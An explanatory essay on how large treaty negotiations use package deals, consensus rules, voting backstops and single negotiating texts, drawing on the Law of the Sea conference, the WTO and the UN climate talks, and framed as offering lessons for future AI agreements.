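# Package deals, consensus rules and single negotiating texts in large treaty talks, and what they offer AI agreements

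## What package deals, consensus and single texts are

Package deals, consensus rules and single negotiating texts are ways for governments to agree on a treaty when a hundred or more take part in the talks. In a package deal, they settle many issues together, so that a state's gain on one issue makes up for its loss on another. Under a consensus rule, they decide without a vote, and a decision stands unless a state present formally objects. A single negotiating text is one draft, usually written by the chair (the person or host government that presides over the talks), that replaces the states' rival drafts. The conference that wrote the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea between 1973 and 1982 combined all three, and negotiators on world trade and climate change have since used versions of them.

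States are equal in law but very unequal in power, and a treaty conference has to deal with both facts. Shares of trade give a rough measure of the inequality. In March 2026, 66 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements, decided to go ahead with a set of digital-trade rules among themselves. Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, puts their share of global trade at about 70 percent. The WTO has 166 members with one vote each, so the other 100 hold a majority of the votes but account for only about 30 percent of the trade. If simple majorities made trade law, those 100 could write rules that mostly governed other members' trade, and the 66 would have good reason to ignore them.

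A treaty achieves little if the strong ignore it, as when the largest fleets stay outside a limit on fishing or the largest emitters stay outside a limit on emissions. If the strong write the treaty alone, it lacks legitimacy, because the weak had no say in rules that apply to them. One solution is to weight the votes, as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank do. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, contrasts those bodies with the WTO, where consensus gives every member an equal voice, "at least in theory", and warns that a minority is unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against its vital interests. States at the sea conference had come to much the same view by 1974, when they settled their rules of procedure. According to a United Nations retrospective (2014), they thought that simply voting through a majority view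 on such important matters would not produce a lasting legal regime.

### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Under a footnote to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (1994), a WTO body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), written during a debate about changing the system, still treats that footnote as the standard in force. A member that stays away from the meeting, or that dislikes the proposal but keeps quiet, therefore cannot block it.

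A state can even criticize a decision openly without blocking it. When UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, sent a draft convention on bills of exchange to the General Assembly, France did not oppose the consensus but asked for the record to show that it thought the text had flaws that would discourage states from joining (UNCITRAL, 2007).

Unanimity is stricter than consensus, since every state must actively support the decision rather than just not object. Suppose 60 of 100 states favour a text and the other 40 dislike it, but not enough to object. The text passes by consensus, though it lacks unanimous support and would fall short of a two-thirds majority if the 40 voted against it. If 99 states favour the text and one formally objects, consensus fails, even though the text would easily win a two-thirds vote. So consensus can be easier to reach than a voting majority when many states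 mildly oppose a text, but much harder when a few are determined to block it.

Most UN bodies decide by consensus out of habit, although their members have a right to vote. According to UN legal opinions collected by UNCITRAL, any single member may insist on a vote, except in the rare bodies whose rules allow only consensus. A body has a voting backstop if its rules permit a majority vote when consensus fails. The backstop affects negotiations long before any vote, because a lone objector knows that the others can go ahead anyway. Without one, a single participant can, in a phrase that UNCITRAL repeats, "hold the others to ransom". The sea conference had a backstop, the WTO has one that its members almost never use, and the parties to the climate convention have never managed to agree on one.

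The chair, called the presidency in climate talks, judges whether consensus exists. By custom the chair looks round the room, bangs a gavel and declares "I hear no objections, it is so decided". Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, points out that the climate talks have no working definition of consensus, so countries can dispute whether a single objection is enough to block a decision.

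An equal right to object does not make states equal. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that members differ in their ability to keep up a veto. A small country that depends on a larger one for aid or export markets can quickly put them at risk by objecting. The paper adds that consensus favours the status quo, which suits some states much better than others.

### Packages, texts and brackets

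In an invented example of a package deal, two states are negotiating over fishing and shipping. The fishing proposal would leave the first state 5 points better off and the second 3 points worse off. The shipping proposal would leave the first state 2 points worse off and the second 4 points better off. Under consensus, neither proposal can pass alone, because the state that loses from it will object. Together, they leave the first state 3 points better off and the second 1 point better off, so neither has a reason to object.

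For example, the *Punta del Este Declaration* (1986) launched the Uruguay Round, trade talks that ran until 1994 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. The declaration put tropical products on the same agenda as intellectual property, so that a developing country could accept new patent rules in exchange for better access to markets for its crops.

A package deal works only if states must accept all of it. If the first state could accept the fishing proposal and drop the one on shipping, the second would not have agreed. Ordinarily, under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state may join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provisions as they apply to that state, unless the treaty rules this out or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The sea conference ruled out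 all reservations except those that particular articles expressly permit.

Trade negotiators linked issues into one package through the single undertaking. *The WTO Single Undertaking as Negotiating Technique and Constitutive Metaphor* (Wolfe, 2009) explains it as talks on all subjects at the same time, with every member obliged to accept all the results. The usual slogan is "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The opposite of a single undertaking is a plurilateral agreement, which some members of a larger body make among themselves and which binds only those who join.

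A package deal needs a common text, and a hundred governments will not produce one if each submits its own. In 1975, states at the law of the sea conference asked the chairs of the three main committees to write one draft each, and together these became the single negotiating text. From then on, governments had to argue for changes to a common document instead of defending their own.

Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. A draft might read "[shall] [should]" until one side gives way. UNCITRAL once bracketed whole provisions of a draft convention on time limits for claims in international sales and left a later diplomatic conference to settle them. The number of brackets left in a draft is a rough measure of how much remains to be negotiated.

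### Adopting a text and being bound by it

When a conference adopts a treaty, it fixes the form and content of the text but does not yet oblige any state to carry the treaty out. Adoption needs two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. To be bound, a state must separately declare that it accepts the treaty as binding, most often by ratification. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between the two steps allows governments to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

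The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes law for the states that have accepted it. The text normally sets the condition, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, and sometimes also requires that certain kinds of states be among those ratifying. The sea convention needed 60 ratifications, according to VietNamNet's *Role and significance of 1982 UNCLOS*, and took twelve years to enter into force.

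A state that loses the vote at adoption can therefore decline to ratify. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention on treaty law, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. The four states that voted against the sea convention in 1982 had no obligations under it. A state can also decline to ratify if it stayed silent while a text was adopted by consensus, or if it voted in favour and then met resistance in its own parliament. Signing a treaty that still needs ratification only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, and the state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join.

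Much the same holds within an existing organisation. Once two thirds of WTO members have accepted an amendment that alters members' rights and obligations, it generally takes effect only for those that have accepted it. However, three quarters of the members may decide that an amendment is so important that any member that has not accepted it by a deadline is free to leave, or may stay only with the consent of the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body.

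In diplomacy, a holdout is a state that refuses to join a deal most others accept, and its outside option is what it gets by staying out. Staying out does not always free a state from a treaty's rules, because they can become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. In 2014 the UN Secretary-General noted that this had happened to most of the sea convention, and according to the United Nations retrospective, states generally judge one another's conduct by its provisions even when one of them is not a party. But customary law develops slowly and unevenly. A majority that needs a particular strong state in a treaty has to offer terms that the state prefers to its outside option, because winning the adoption vote does not make the state join.

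### Three sets of talks

UN conferences on the law of the sea in 1958 and 1960 failed to agree on how wide a coastal state's territorial sea could be. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, the ambassador of Malta, asked the General Assembly to take up the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and in 1970 the Assembly declared it the common heritage of mankind. The third conference held a short procedural session in New York in 1973 and, according to the United Nations legal library, began on the substance in Caracas in 1974 without a basic draft. It produced a single negotiating text in 1975 and a consolidated version in 1977. The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982, and 117 states signed it on 10 December, the day it opened for signature. The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, and by November 2014 it had 166 parties, including the European Union.

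Ministers launched the Uruguay Round of trade talks in September 1986 and planned to finish in four years, but the talks took more than seven. *Uruguay Round*, the WTO's short history of the talks, describes a December 1990 meeting in Brussels that was meant to conclude them but broke up over farm trade. A year later Arthur Dunkel, GATT's director-general, presented a complete draft, which became the basis of the final deal. Negotiators finished on 15 December 1993, ministers signed the deal in Marrakesh in April 1994, and the WTO came into being on 1 January 1995.

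The next round began in Doha in November 2001, again as a single undertaking, with a deadline of 1 January 2005. WTO's *How the negotiations are organized* lists that date among the missed deadlines, and members have never completed the round. Their ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 ended without an overall declaration.

**Climate.** Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. Its parties have met since 1995 as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for developed countries, in 1997. They failed to formally adopt a successor in Copenhagen in 2009, then adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Depledge sees the COP's role shifting towards political signals now that the Paris Agreement is in force and its rulebook is written. Much of this signalling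 happens in the cover decision, the overarching political text that each conference tries to adopt alongside its technical decisions.

No global treaty on advanced AI exists. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

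## Setting the decision rule before the substance

A conference has to agree on how it will make decisions before it can make any. The rule determines which states can block a text, and so whose agreement the others have to win. Governments fight over the rule as hard as they fight over the treaty. The law of the sea conference spent about six months settling its rule and then worked under it for eight years. The parties to the climate convention were already arguing about theirs in 1994, and in November 2026 they again failed to settle it.

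### Four rules and the case for each

Unanimity gives the most certainty because every government has said yes, so none can later claim that it disliked the text and merely kept quiet. It suits a small group whose agreement would collapse if any member backed out. Among nearly 200 states it is nearly unworkable, since one delegation still waiting for instructions from its capital could hold up a decision.

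The main argument for consensus without a voting backstop is political. A government has to persuade its parliament and public to accept a trade agreement, and a parliament is less likely to pass the necessary laws if other countries have outvoted its government (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, 2025, *On the Rocks*). Many small states also like the rule. In 2024 two groups of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries defended it at the WTO as a protection for weaker members, though Wolfe and Ungphakorn call that claim naive. The main argument against the rule is that an objector can wait until the others meet its demands. In *Framework for the Future*, a study of voting in the climate talks, Kemp (2014) cites political scientists' "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that a text can be no stronger than its most reluctant participant will accept.

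A voting backstop lets negotiators seek consensus first and vote if they cannot reach it, but it is hard to decide when to stop seeking consensus. If a majority can end the search whenever it likes, the rule amounts to majority voting with a delay. If ending the search itself requires consensus, any party can block the vote, so the backstop has no effect.

A simple majority vote is the quickest and clearest rule. Depledge argues that being able to vote would leave far less room for procedural disputes. But a majority may not include the states a treaty needs, and bodies that are allowed to vote often choose not to. Kemp cites a survey by Hovi and Sprinz in which 79 percent of international institutions practised consensus, although only 47 percent had it in their rules.

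### The sea conference: a vote, but not yet

On 16 November 1973, a few weeks before the sea conference opened, the UN General Assembly approved what diplomats called a gentleman's agreement. It said that the conference should make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance, and should not vote on them until it had exhausted those efforts. The Assembly's reasons were that the problems of the oceans were closely connected and that the convention needed the widest possible acceptance. It left the conference to settle who would decide that those efforts were exhausted, and by what majority.

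The first session, in New York that December, was supposed to settle this but did not. Canada complained that most of the meetings had been spent electing officers. The summary record of the United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973) shows that on the last day the conference's president, H. S. Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, proposed informal consultations over the winter and a final decision by 27 June 1974, "if necessary by voting". The United States objected that the conference was resigning itself to votes. Amerasinghe replied that the deadline would push delegations towards consensus. At Argentina's suggestion, the conference also agreed that a simple majority would be enough to adopt its rules, unless it first decided that the question was important enough to need two thirds.

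Amerasinghe was right about the deadline. The conference adopted its rules of procedure by consensus on 27 June 1974, the last day available, according to the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure For the Third U.N. Conference* (1974). If delegations had not agreed, they would have voted on the rules that day, and any state that held out would have risked a rule it liked less.

Under the new rules, a matter of substance had to pass through several stages before a vote:

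1. When the matter first came up for a vote, the president could put the vote off for a limited time.
2. During the delay, the president had to try to bring about general agreement, and had to report the results to the conference before the delay ended.
3. The conference then had to determine that all efforts at reaching general agreement had failed. This took a double majority: two thirds of the states present and voting, and those two thirds had to include more than half of all the states taking part in the session.
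4. At least two working days had to pass between the announcement of a vote and the vote itself.

A decision on the substance needed the same double majority. The second requirement, a majority of the states participating in the session, makes abstentions and absences count against a proposal. If 150 states take part and 60 of them abstain or stay away, two thirds of the remaining 90 is only 60 votes. But a majority of 150 is 76, so the proposal needs 76 of the 90 votes cast. A well-organised bloc therefore cannot pass a text when half the participating states are absent.

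The conference used the full procedure in April 1982, after it had a complete draft convention. Delegations had submitted 30 formal amendments. The president by then, Tommy Koh of Singapore, put off voting on them for eight calendar days, as he explained in a United Nations note of 7 April (1982), and used the time to look for compromises. On 23 April he asked the conference to determine that efforts at agreement were exhausted. The record of the United Nations' *174th Plenary meeting* (1982) shows that the developing countries' Group of 77 and the Soviet bloc were in favour. The United States thought the step unwarranted, and West Germany said it could not join any consensus on the point. Japan and Britain did not oppose it, on the understanding that talks would continue. Koh then asked whether anyone objected. No one did, so he declared the matter decided by consensus, without a vote that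 would have required a double majority.

The cooling-off rules were also easy to bend. The United States argued that "working days" meant Monday to Friday, so voting could not begin before Wednesday 28 April. Koh wanted to start on Monday the 26th, and ruled that Saturday and Sunday would count as working days. He also urged delegations to withdraw their amendments, because voting on them could unravel the whole package, and several did. The conference adopted the convention by a vote on 30 April.

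The rules therefore postponed voting for eight years and then allowed it within about three weeks. For most of that time no group could use a majority to get its way, so delegations had to negotiate. By the end, no single state could block the convention. Writing during the talks, Buzan (1981) called the conference "a major international experiment in decision making by consensus" in *Negotiating by Consensus*. The experiment had mixed results, since the convention was not adopted by consensus.

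### The WTO: a vote that nobody will use

On paper, the WTO can resort to a vote much more easily than the sea conference could. Under Article IX of its founding agreement, members vote if they cannot reach consensus. Most decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but some need more, such as three quarters to waive a member's obligations. Ordinary decisions have no cooling-off period comparable to the sea conference's, and nobody has to establish that efforts to reach consensus have failed.

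WTO members have voted only once, by mistake. Wolfe and Ungphakorn recount that members voted in July 1995 to admit Ecuador, then realised they had misread the rules and had a consensus anyway. When members could not agree on a new director-general in 1999, they still refused to vote because they feared it would set a precedent for bigger questions. In 2020 a group of academics and activists urged them to use the three-quarters rule to waive patent obligations on COVID-19 products, but they did not use it.

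Wolfe and Ungphakorn explain that WTO members avoid votes because WTO agreements limit what governments may do at home. If a vote required the United States to repeal its farm legislation, or Japan to open its rice market fully, they suggest, the losers would not comply and the system would unravel. The 1994 act that put the WTO agreements into effect in the United States makes it a US objective to keep decisions by consensus. Any member that feared a vote could also block the agenda of the meeting called to hold it. So a lone objector at the WTO has little to fear from Article IX, whereas the sea conference's rule put pressure on delegations because they believed the others would eventually use it.

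Under Article X:9, WTO members may add a plurilateral agreement to the rulebook "exclusively by consensus", which rules out a vote even on paper. The usual argument for consensus, that nobody should have to accept an obligation against its will, hardly applies here, because a member that would owe nothing under such an agreement can still block it. In 2024 India blocked an investment agreement that about three quarters of the members wanted to add. India argues that such deals take time and attention from issues that matter more to developing countries. Wolfe and Ungphakorn doubt this, since many of the agreement's supporters were themselves small developing countries.

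The WTO also shows what happens when closely linked decisions follow different rules. Rulings in trade disputes take effect unless members decide by consensus to reject them, so the losing side cannot block a ruling alone. The WTO's founders chose this rule because single countries had been blocking rulings under the GATT. But members must agree by ordinary consensus to appoint the judges who hear appeals. The United States refused to agree to new appointments, and by the end of 2020 no judges were left. A losing government can now stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. By May 2025 the United States had blocked a proposal to restart appointments, backed by 130 members, more than 80 times.

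### Climate: the rule that never passed

The 1992 climate convention required the parties to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first conference. The consensus requirement let any state that wanted to keep its veto over other decisions block the voting rule.

At first nobody expected the voting rule to cause trouble. Governments had negotiated the convention under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, though they never used it. The secretariat put the same provision into draft rule 42, borrowing from an earlier treaty on hazardous waste. Then oil exporters, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, began to insist that decisions of substance be taken only by consensus. Depledge describes American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel and car industries advising them, sometimes by passing notes or whispering to delegates during meetings. The Argentine chair of the talks,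 Raúl Estrada Oyuela, eventually barred anyone without a government badge from the floor. Small island states and Germany had already proposed protocols with binding emission targets, and the exporters plainly wanted a consensus rule so that they could block one.

But the exporters were not the only obstacle, because governments also disagreed about votes on money. Donors, led by the United States and France, insisted on consensus for financial decisions. Developing countries, which would receive the money and were far more numerous, wanted to vote on them. Both quarrels are visible in the four versions of rule 42 in the UNFCCC's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (1994), a draft from October of that year:

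| Version | Most matters of substance | Money | New protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | No separate rule | Two thirds, three quarters or consensus (in brackets) |
| B | Consensus only | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| C | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Consensus only | Two thirds or three quarters (in brackets) |
| D | Consensus only | Two-thirds vote | Consensus only |

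Under version C, a majority could outvote the oil exporters but not the donors, while under version D the reverse was true. Negotiators found a possible compromise on financial decisions, which was to require majorities of both donors and recipients, as some other bodies do, but the United States and some European countries held out for consensus. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, then proposed that a three-quarters majority should decide everything, including money. Developing countries liked the idea, but donors could not accept it because they would always have lost such votes. Depledge reports that observers saw the proposal as a tactical move with no chance of success.

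The first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, ended without an agreed decision rule. Since then, the parties have applied the draft rules of procedure as though they had adopted them, except for rule 42, which covers voting. They decide by consensus because they could not agree on any other rule.

Zimbabwe, which presided over the next conference in 1996, had a list of options compiled that included a seven-eighths majority. The choice of fraction matters a good deal. If all 198 parties to the climate convention vote yes or no, the numbers are as follows.

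| Rule | Yes votes needed | Fewest states that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | 1 |
| Seven eighths | 174 | 25 |
| Three quarters | 149 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 132 | 67 |
| Simple majority | 100 | 99 |

The blocking number is 198 minus the yes votes needed, plus one. Seven eighths of 198 is 173.25, so a text needs 174 votes, and 25 states voting no leave it one short. If some parties abstain, the blocking number falls, because the fraction applies only to votes cast. With 150 states voting, 51 can block a two-thirds majority. Even the seven-eighths rule would have changed the climate talks. Six countries openly opposed the Copenhagen Accord in 2009 and stopped its formal adoption, but under that rule they would have needed 19 more states to block it.

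A lower threshold would not always favour stronger action, though. At the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, the European Union wanted the cover decision to mention a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, a report for a network generally critical of rich countries' positions, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries, while groups with more than 100 members between them did not back the idea. The two figures cannot both be right. But even with 130 votes, the roadmap would have fallen two short of a two-thirds majority if every party had voted.

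### Three attempts to replace the rule

In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea tried to get around the problem. Adopting the rules of procedure takes consensus, but amending the convention takes only a three-quarters vote, so they proposed writing a voting rule into the convention. As Depledge notes, however, an amendment applies only to the governments that ratify it, so a voting rule could have covered some parties and not others at the same conference. Two rounds of consultations failed to win enough support. The proposal remains on the provisional agenda, but the parties have not discussed it since 2018. *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting, reports that they set it aside again on the opening day in Antalya (Goodfellow 2026).

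Russia made the next attempt, for different reasons. In 2012 the chair of the Doha conference had ignored Russia's request to speak and declared a decision adopted. At the next session, in Bonn in June 2013, Russia demanded a new agenda item on how the parties take decisions, and refused to accept the agenda of one of the two standing committees without it. Kemp records that the committee lost its full two weeks to the dispute. During that time the chair put one of his procedural rulings to a vote by show of hands, and a great many delegations abstained. Depledge suspects that many did not know what to do because votes were so rare. Russia got its item onto the agenda of the following conference, and the parties have consulted on it every year since without result.

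Voting rules came up again in Antalya, with more support than before. Tuvalu, backed by Monaco, asked for a working group on voting options. The Arab Group opposed this and called consensus the only way forward. A group of countries that includes Mexico wanted to adopt the draft rules, including the voting rule. Panama went furthest. In a letter to the conference's two presidencies, quoted in Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026), it demanded a way to take decisions by simple majority when consensus fails, and threatened to object to any decision that left the present rules unchanged, which under consensus would amount to a veto.

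It did not work. The first draft of the cover decision offered high-level consultations on how the talks take decisions, but described the process as "consensus based". The cover decision later collapsed over other disputes, and Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties also failed to agree on the separate item on decision-making. Under draft rule 16, an unfinished item moves automatically to the next session's agenda, so this one will come up again in 2027. On 3 December the head of the UN climate secretariat, Simon Stiell, announced changes to its work, including more year-round diplomacy and more advice to presidencies. These changes stop short of dropping consensus, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026), though Stiell offered UN support if governments asked to go further.

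### How an unused vote changes the bargaining

A voting backstop can help parties reach consensus even if they never use it. Kemp calls this building consensus "in the shadow of a vote", and cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties could vote but had passed every decision by consensus.

In an invented example, a proposed decision would leave an oil exporter 4 points worse off than no decision, and a softened version would leave it 1 point worse off. The other states would gain 6 points from the full version and 5 from the softened one, plus 2 more if the exporter cooperated. If decisions require consensus, the exporter blocks both versions and loses nothing. If a vote can be held when consensus fails, the exporter expects to lose it and end up 4 points worse off, so it accepts the softened version and loses only 1. The other states prefer this too, because with the exporter's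 cooperation they gain 7 points instead of 6. The chair then declares consensus, and the record doesn't show that the possibility of a vote changed the outcome.

In the 2012 climate talks, governments could not agree on who should chair the body that would negotiate the Paris Agreement. The South African ambassador running the talks, Nozipho Joyce Mxakato-Diseko, threatened to call a vote, which the rules allow for elections. The parties compromised on co-chairs, and no vote took place.

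Defenders of consensus reply that a state that loses a vote on a treaty can decline to ratify it. In the example, the exporter would then be back at 0, so the threat of losing 4 would have no force. This is a serious objection for treaties, but an outvoted state cannot opt out in this way from the many decisions that never go to ratification, such as who chairs a body, what goes on an agenda, how a fund operates and what a cover decision includes.

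Consensus also does not guarantee ratification. The climate parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol by consensus, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. Negotiators may weaken a text to win over a reluctant state that then fails to ratify it.

Member states can also make staying out less attractive. If the other states in the example limited some benefit of the treaty to its members, and the exporter lost 2 points by staying out, it would again do better to accept the softened text and lose 1. Kemp suggests that the climate regime could restrict access to carbon markets and climate finance in this way. Kemp also argues that a strong agreement among most states may achieve more than a weak one among all of them.

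Whether that is true depends on which states leave. A two-thirds majority of 198 parties could leave out 66 states, possibly including the largest emitters. The objection is strongest when a treaty cannot work without a few particular states and those states have little to lose by staying out. The United States voted against the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982 and has never joined, and the double majority gave the other states no way to bring it in.

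## Choosing which issues go into one package

When the issue under discussion offers a reluctant state no gain, negotiators can look for one in another issue.

### Three states and three issues

In an invented example, state A has a large navy, state B has a long coastline and state C has no coast. They are negotiating over a right of passage for ships, zones in which coastal states would control the fish and oil, and a scheme to share revenue from deep-seabed mining. The table scores each issue against what the states would have with no agreement.

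| State | Ship passage | Coastal resource zones | Shared seabed revenue | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| B | −2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |
| C | 0 | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Under consensus, none of the three issues can be adopted alone. B objects to passage, A and C object to the zones, and A and B object to sharing seabed revenue. No pair can be adopted either, because passage and zones leave C at −1, passage and seabed revenue leave B at −3, and zones and seabed revenue leave A at −3. Only the package of all three gives every state a gain.

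If A's loss from the seabed scheme rises from 1 to 4, perhaps because a new government dislikes it, A's total falls to −1 and A drops out. Removing the scheme brings A back, at +3, but leaves C at −1, so C objects. The states can no longer agree on a package, whether or not it includes the seabed scheme.

They can still reach a deal in two ways. The first is to share only half the revenue. If that halves every gain and loss on the issue, A ends up at +1, B at +2.5 and C at +0.5. Any share between one third and three quarters would work. The second is to drop the scheme and compensate C. If A and B give C 1 point each, they keep 2 apiece and C ends up at +1. The total gain is then 5 points, compared with 4 under the half share.

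### When another issue helps and when it adds a veto

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. It shows that adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, reduce or destroy the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. In the example, the seabed scheme creates such a zone when party A loses 1 point from it and destroys the zone when A loses 4.

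An extra issue helps if it raises a reluctant state above its outside option without pushing any other state below its own. It creates a new veto if a state that would have accepted the smaller package rejects the larger one. A state may reject a package even if the total gain is positive. With A's loss at 4, the full package is still worth 3 points to the three states together, but A refuses it.

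Sebenius also found that linkage can produce one-sided gains for a powerful state. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought this was the motive behind most of the well-known linkages of their time. A country that dominated one area tried to use its position there to win in others. They contrasted this with linkage for mutual benefit, which works like trade.

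The two can look alike to outsiders. Suppose A and B drop the seabed scheme and pay C nothing, but A threatens to withdraw a trade preference worth 4 points to C unless C lets the rest pass. C accepts a loss of 1 point to avoid a loss of 4. Nobody objects, so the deal passes by consensus, and C is worse off than before the talks began.

Real negotiators also have no table of scores. Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, reports that even the largest developing-country delegations in Geneva admit they do not really know what their best alternative to a deal would be. Beesley (1983), in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III*, gives an example from the sea conference, where he was ambassador for Canada, one of the coastal states. Singapore's delegation was about to follow its instructions and join the coastal states when someone suggested that it belonged with their opponents,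 the landlocked and "geographically disadvantaged" states. States worked out what they wanted partly by negotiating, which is one reason large packages take so long.

In a 1991 work on climate talks, Sebenius named four features that had "virtually guaranteed" the length of the sea conference: near-universal participation, decisions by consensus wherever possible, a comprehensive agenda and a single package deal. The blog post *Sebenius on climate change* (2011) found all four in the climate talks and added that a package deal brings together the largest possible number of opponents at once. Each issue that brings in a supporter, as in the three-state example, also brings in the states that dislike it, and the deal survives only if all of them get enough from other issues in the package.

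### Why negotiators stopped letting states pick

The 1958 conference on the law of the sea produced four separate conventions, and governments ratified the ones they liked. Beesley admits that Canada did the same, ratifying only the convention on the continental shelf because it planned to do things that might be incompatible with some of the others.

When governments planned a new conference in 1970, they disagreed about how much it should cover. The Soviet Union had been proposing a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles with a corridor of high seas through straits. The United States soon joined the proposal, and the two countries added fisheries to it. The major powers wanted to limit the conference to a "manageable package" like this one. Developing countries, with support from Canada and Norway, called that approach piecemeal and argued that states could not settle some of the issues without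 settling all of them.

The developing countries wanted a wide agenda for bargaining as well as legal reasons. Once naval powers had secured passage through straits, they would have had little reason to concede anything for it. The conference adopted the wide agenda and aimed for one convention so that states could not opt into just the parts they liked. It settled the ban on reservations only in its closing days.

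Trade negotiators learned the same lesson from the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979. It ended in ten agreements that countries could accept or decline one by one, according to *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001). Farm trade suffered most. Separate groups discussed dairy, meat and grains, and a country could stay out of their agreements whatever it did in the rest of the round. The United States said it could not ratify a result without farm reform, but it weakened this threat by refusing to negotiate over its own farm protection. *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of a later book by Davis, describes agriculture as a side issue in a round that made large cuts to tariffs on manufactured goods. Europe refused to change its farm policy, and Japan kept import quotas on products from rice to canned pineapples.

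Wolfe gives several accounts of how the single undertaking entered the Uruguay Round. Some say that its supporters wrote it into the 1986 declaration to get around a group led by Brazil and India that wanted to keep services out of talks under the GATT. Others credit American negotiators, who began to worry about free riding in 1990. Under GATT rules, a tariff cut for one member generally had to extend to all, so a country could benefit from the others' cuts without signing much itself. The American negotiators also had to submit the whole result to Congress as one package and wanted other governments to face the same constraint. A third account dates the idea to 1991, when negotiators planned one system for settling disputes over goods, services and intellectual property and realized that the agreements would have to be joined too.

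### The bargain at sea

The conference gave navies and merchant ships rights of passage in exchange for giving coastal states control of resources. Under the convention, a coastal state may claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, about 22 kilometres. If states on both shores do so, a strait less than 24 nautical miles wide, such as Gibraltar or Hormuz, can fall entirely within territorial waters. Foreign ships normally have only a right of "innocent passage" through territorial waters, which the coastal state may suspend for a time, and submarines must travel on the surface. The naval powers accepted the 12-mile limit because the convention also created "transit passage", a stronger right for ships and aircraft to cross straits used for international navigation. The states bordering a strait may not suspend this right.

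In return, a coastal state gained rights over fish, oil and minerals out to 200 nautical miles, in an area called an exclusive economic zone. The state does not own the water, and other states may still sail through the zone and fly over it. The United States at first opposed wide economic zones. Its negotiator Clingan (1986), in *The 1982 Law of the Sea Treaty*, calls that opposition essentially tactical, something to trade away at the right moment. He thought nobody could believe that the United States objected to controlling the resources off its own coasts.

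The states with little or no coast also had to get something. Beesley recalls that they and the coastal group kept counting their members to show that each group could block a two-thirds vote, and that both meant this as an invitation to negotiate. The landlocked states won rights of access to the sea and a claim to part of the fish that their neighbours do not catch. States that exploit a continental shelf beyond 200 miles must also pay up to 7 percent of the value of what they produce there into an international fund. These provisions resemble the payment to C in the example, though on a small scale.

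The International Seabed Authority (2022), which now regulates mining on the seabed beyond any state's zone, describes the rules for that area as the largest part of the convention and the most difficult to negotiate. Industrial countries wanted their companies to have access to the mineral deposits, and developing countries wanted an international body to mine them for everyone. The compromise was a "parallel system", in which a company applying for a contract had to offer two sites of similar value. It would mine one, and the Authority would reserve the other for its own mining company, the Enterprise, or for developing countries. Miners would also have to make their technology available to the Enterprise.

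Rich and poor countries that produced nickel and other metals on land feared that prices would collapse, and they demanded limits on seabed production. One of them, Canada, worked out the first part of the nickel formula directly with the United States. Clingan thought the resulting limits had no practical effect. He blamed much of the trouble on the drafters' habit of conceding a broad principle and then taking most of it back in the details. The concession cost little money, but it later gave opponents of the convention a principle to attack.

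Finally, states agreed to a system for settling disputes, in which one party can usually take another to a court or tribunal whose decision is binding. The system helps protect what each side gained from the exchange. A naval power that recognises a 200-mile zone can bring a case if the coastal state interferes with navigation there. The coastal state's decisions about how much fish others may catch are largely exempt, so tribunals generally cannot overturn them.

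Coastal states gained most, whether rich or poor. Clingan notes that many developing countries promoted the common heritage of mankind in the committee on the seabed while pressing for large national zones in the committee on coastal waters. He argues that those zones did the most damage to the idea of sharing the oceans' wealth. The United States also gained from them. *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*, a paper by supporters of joining, lists American rights in a 200-mile zone and on a continental shelf that reaches beyond 200 miles off Alaska. Countries whose fleets fished far from home lost access to waters that had been open to them.

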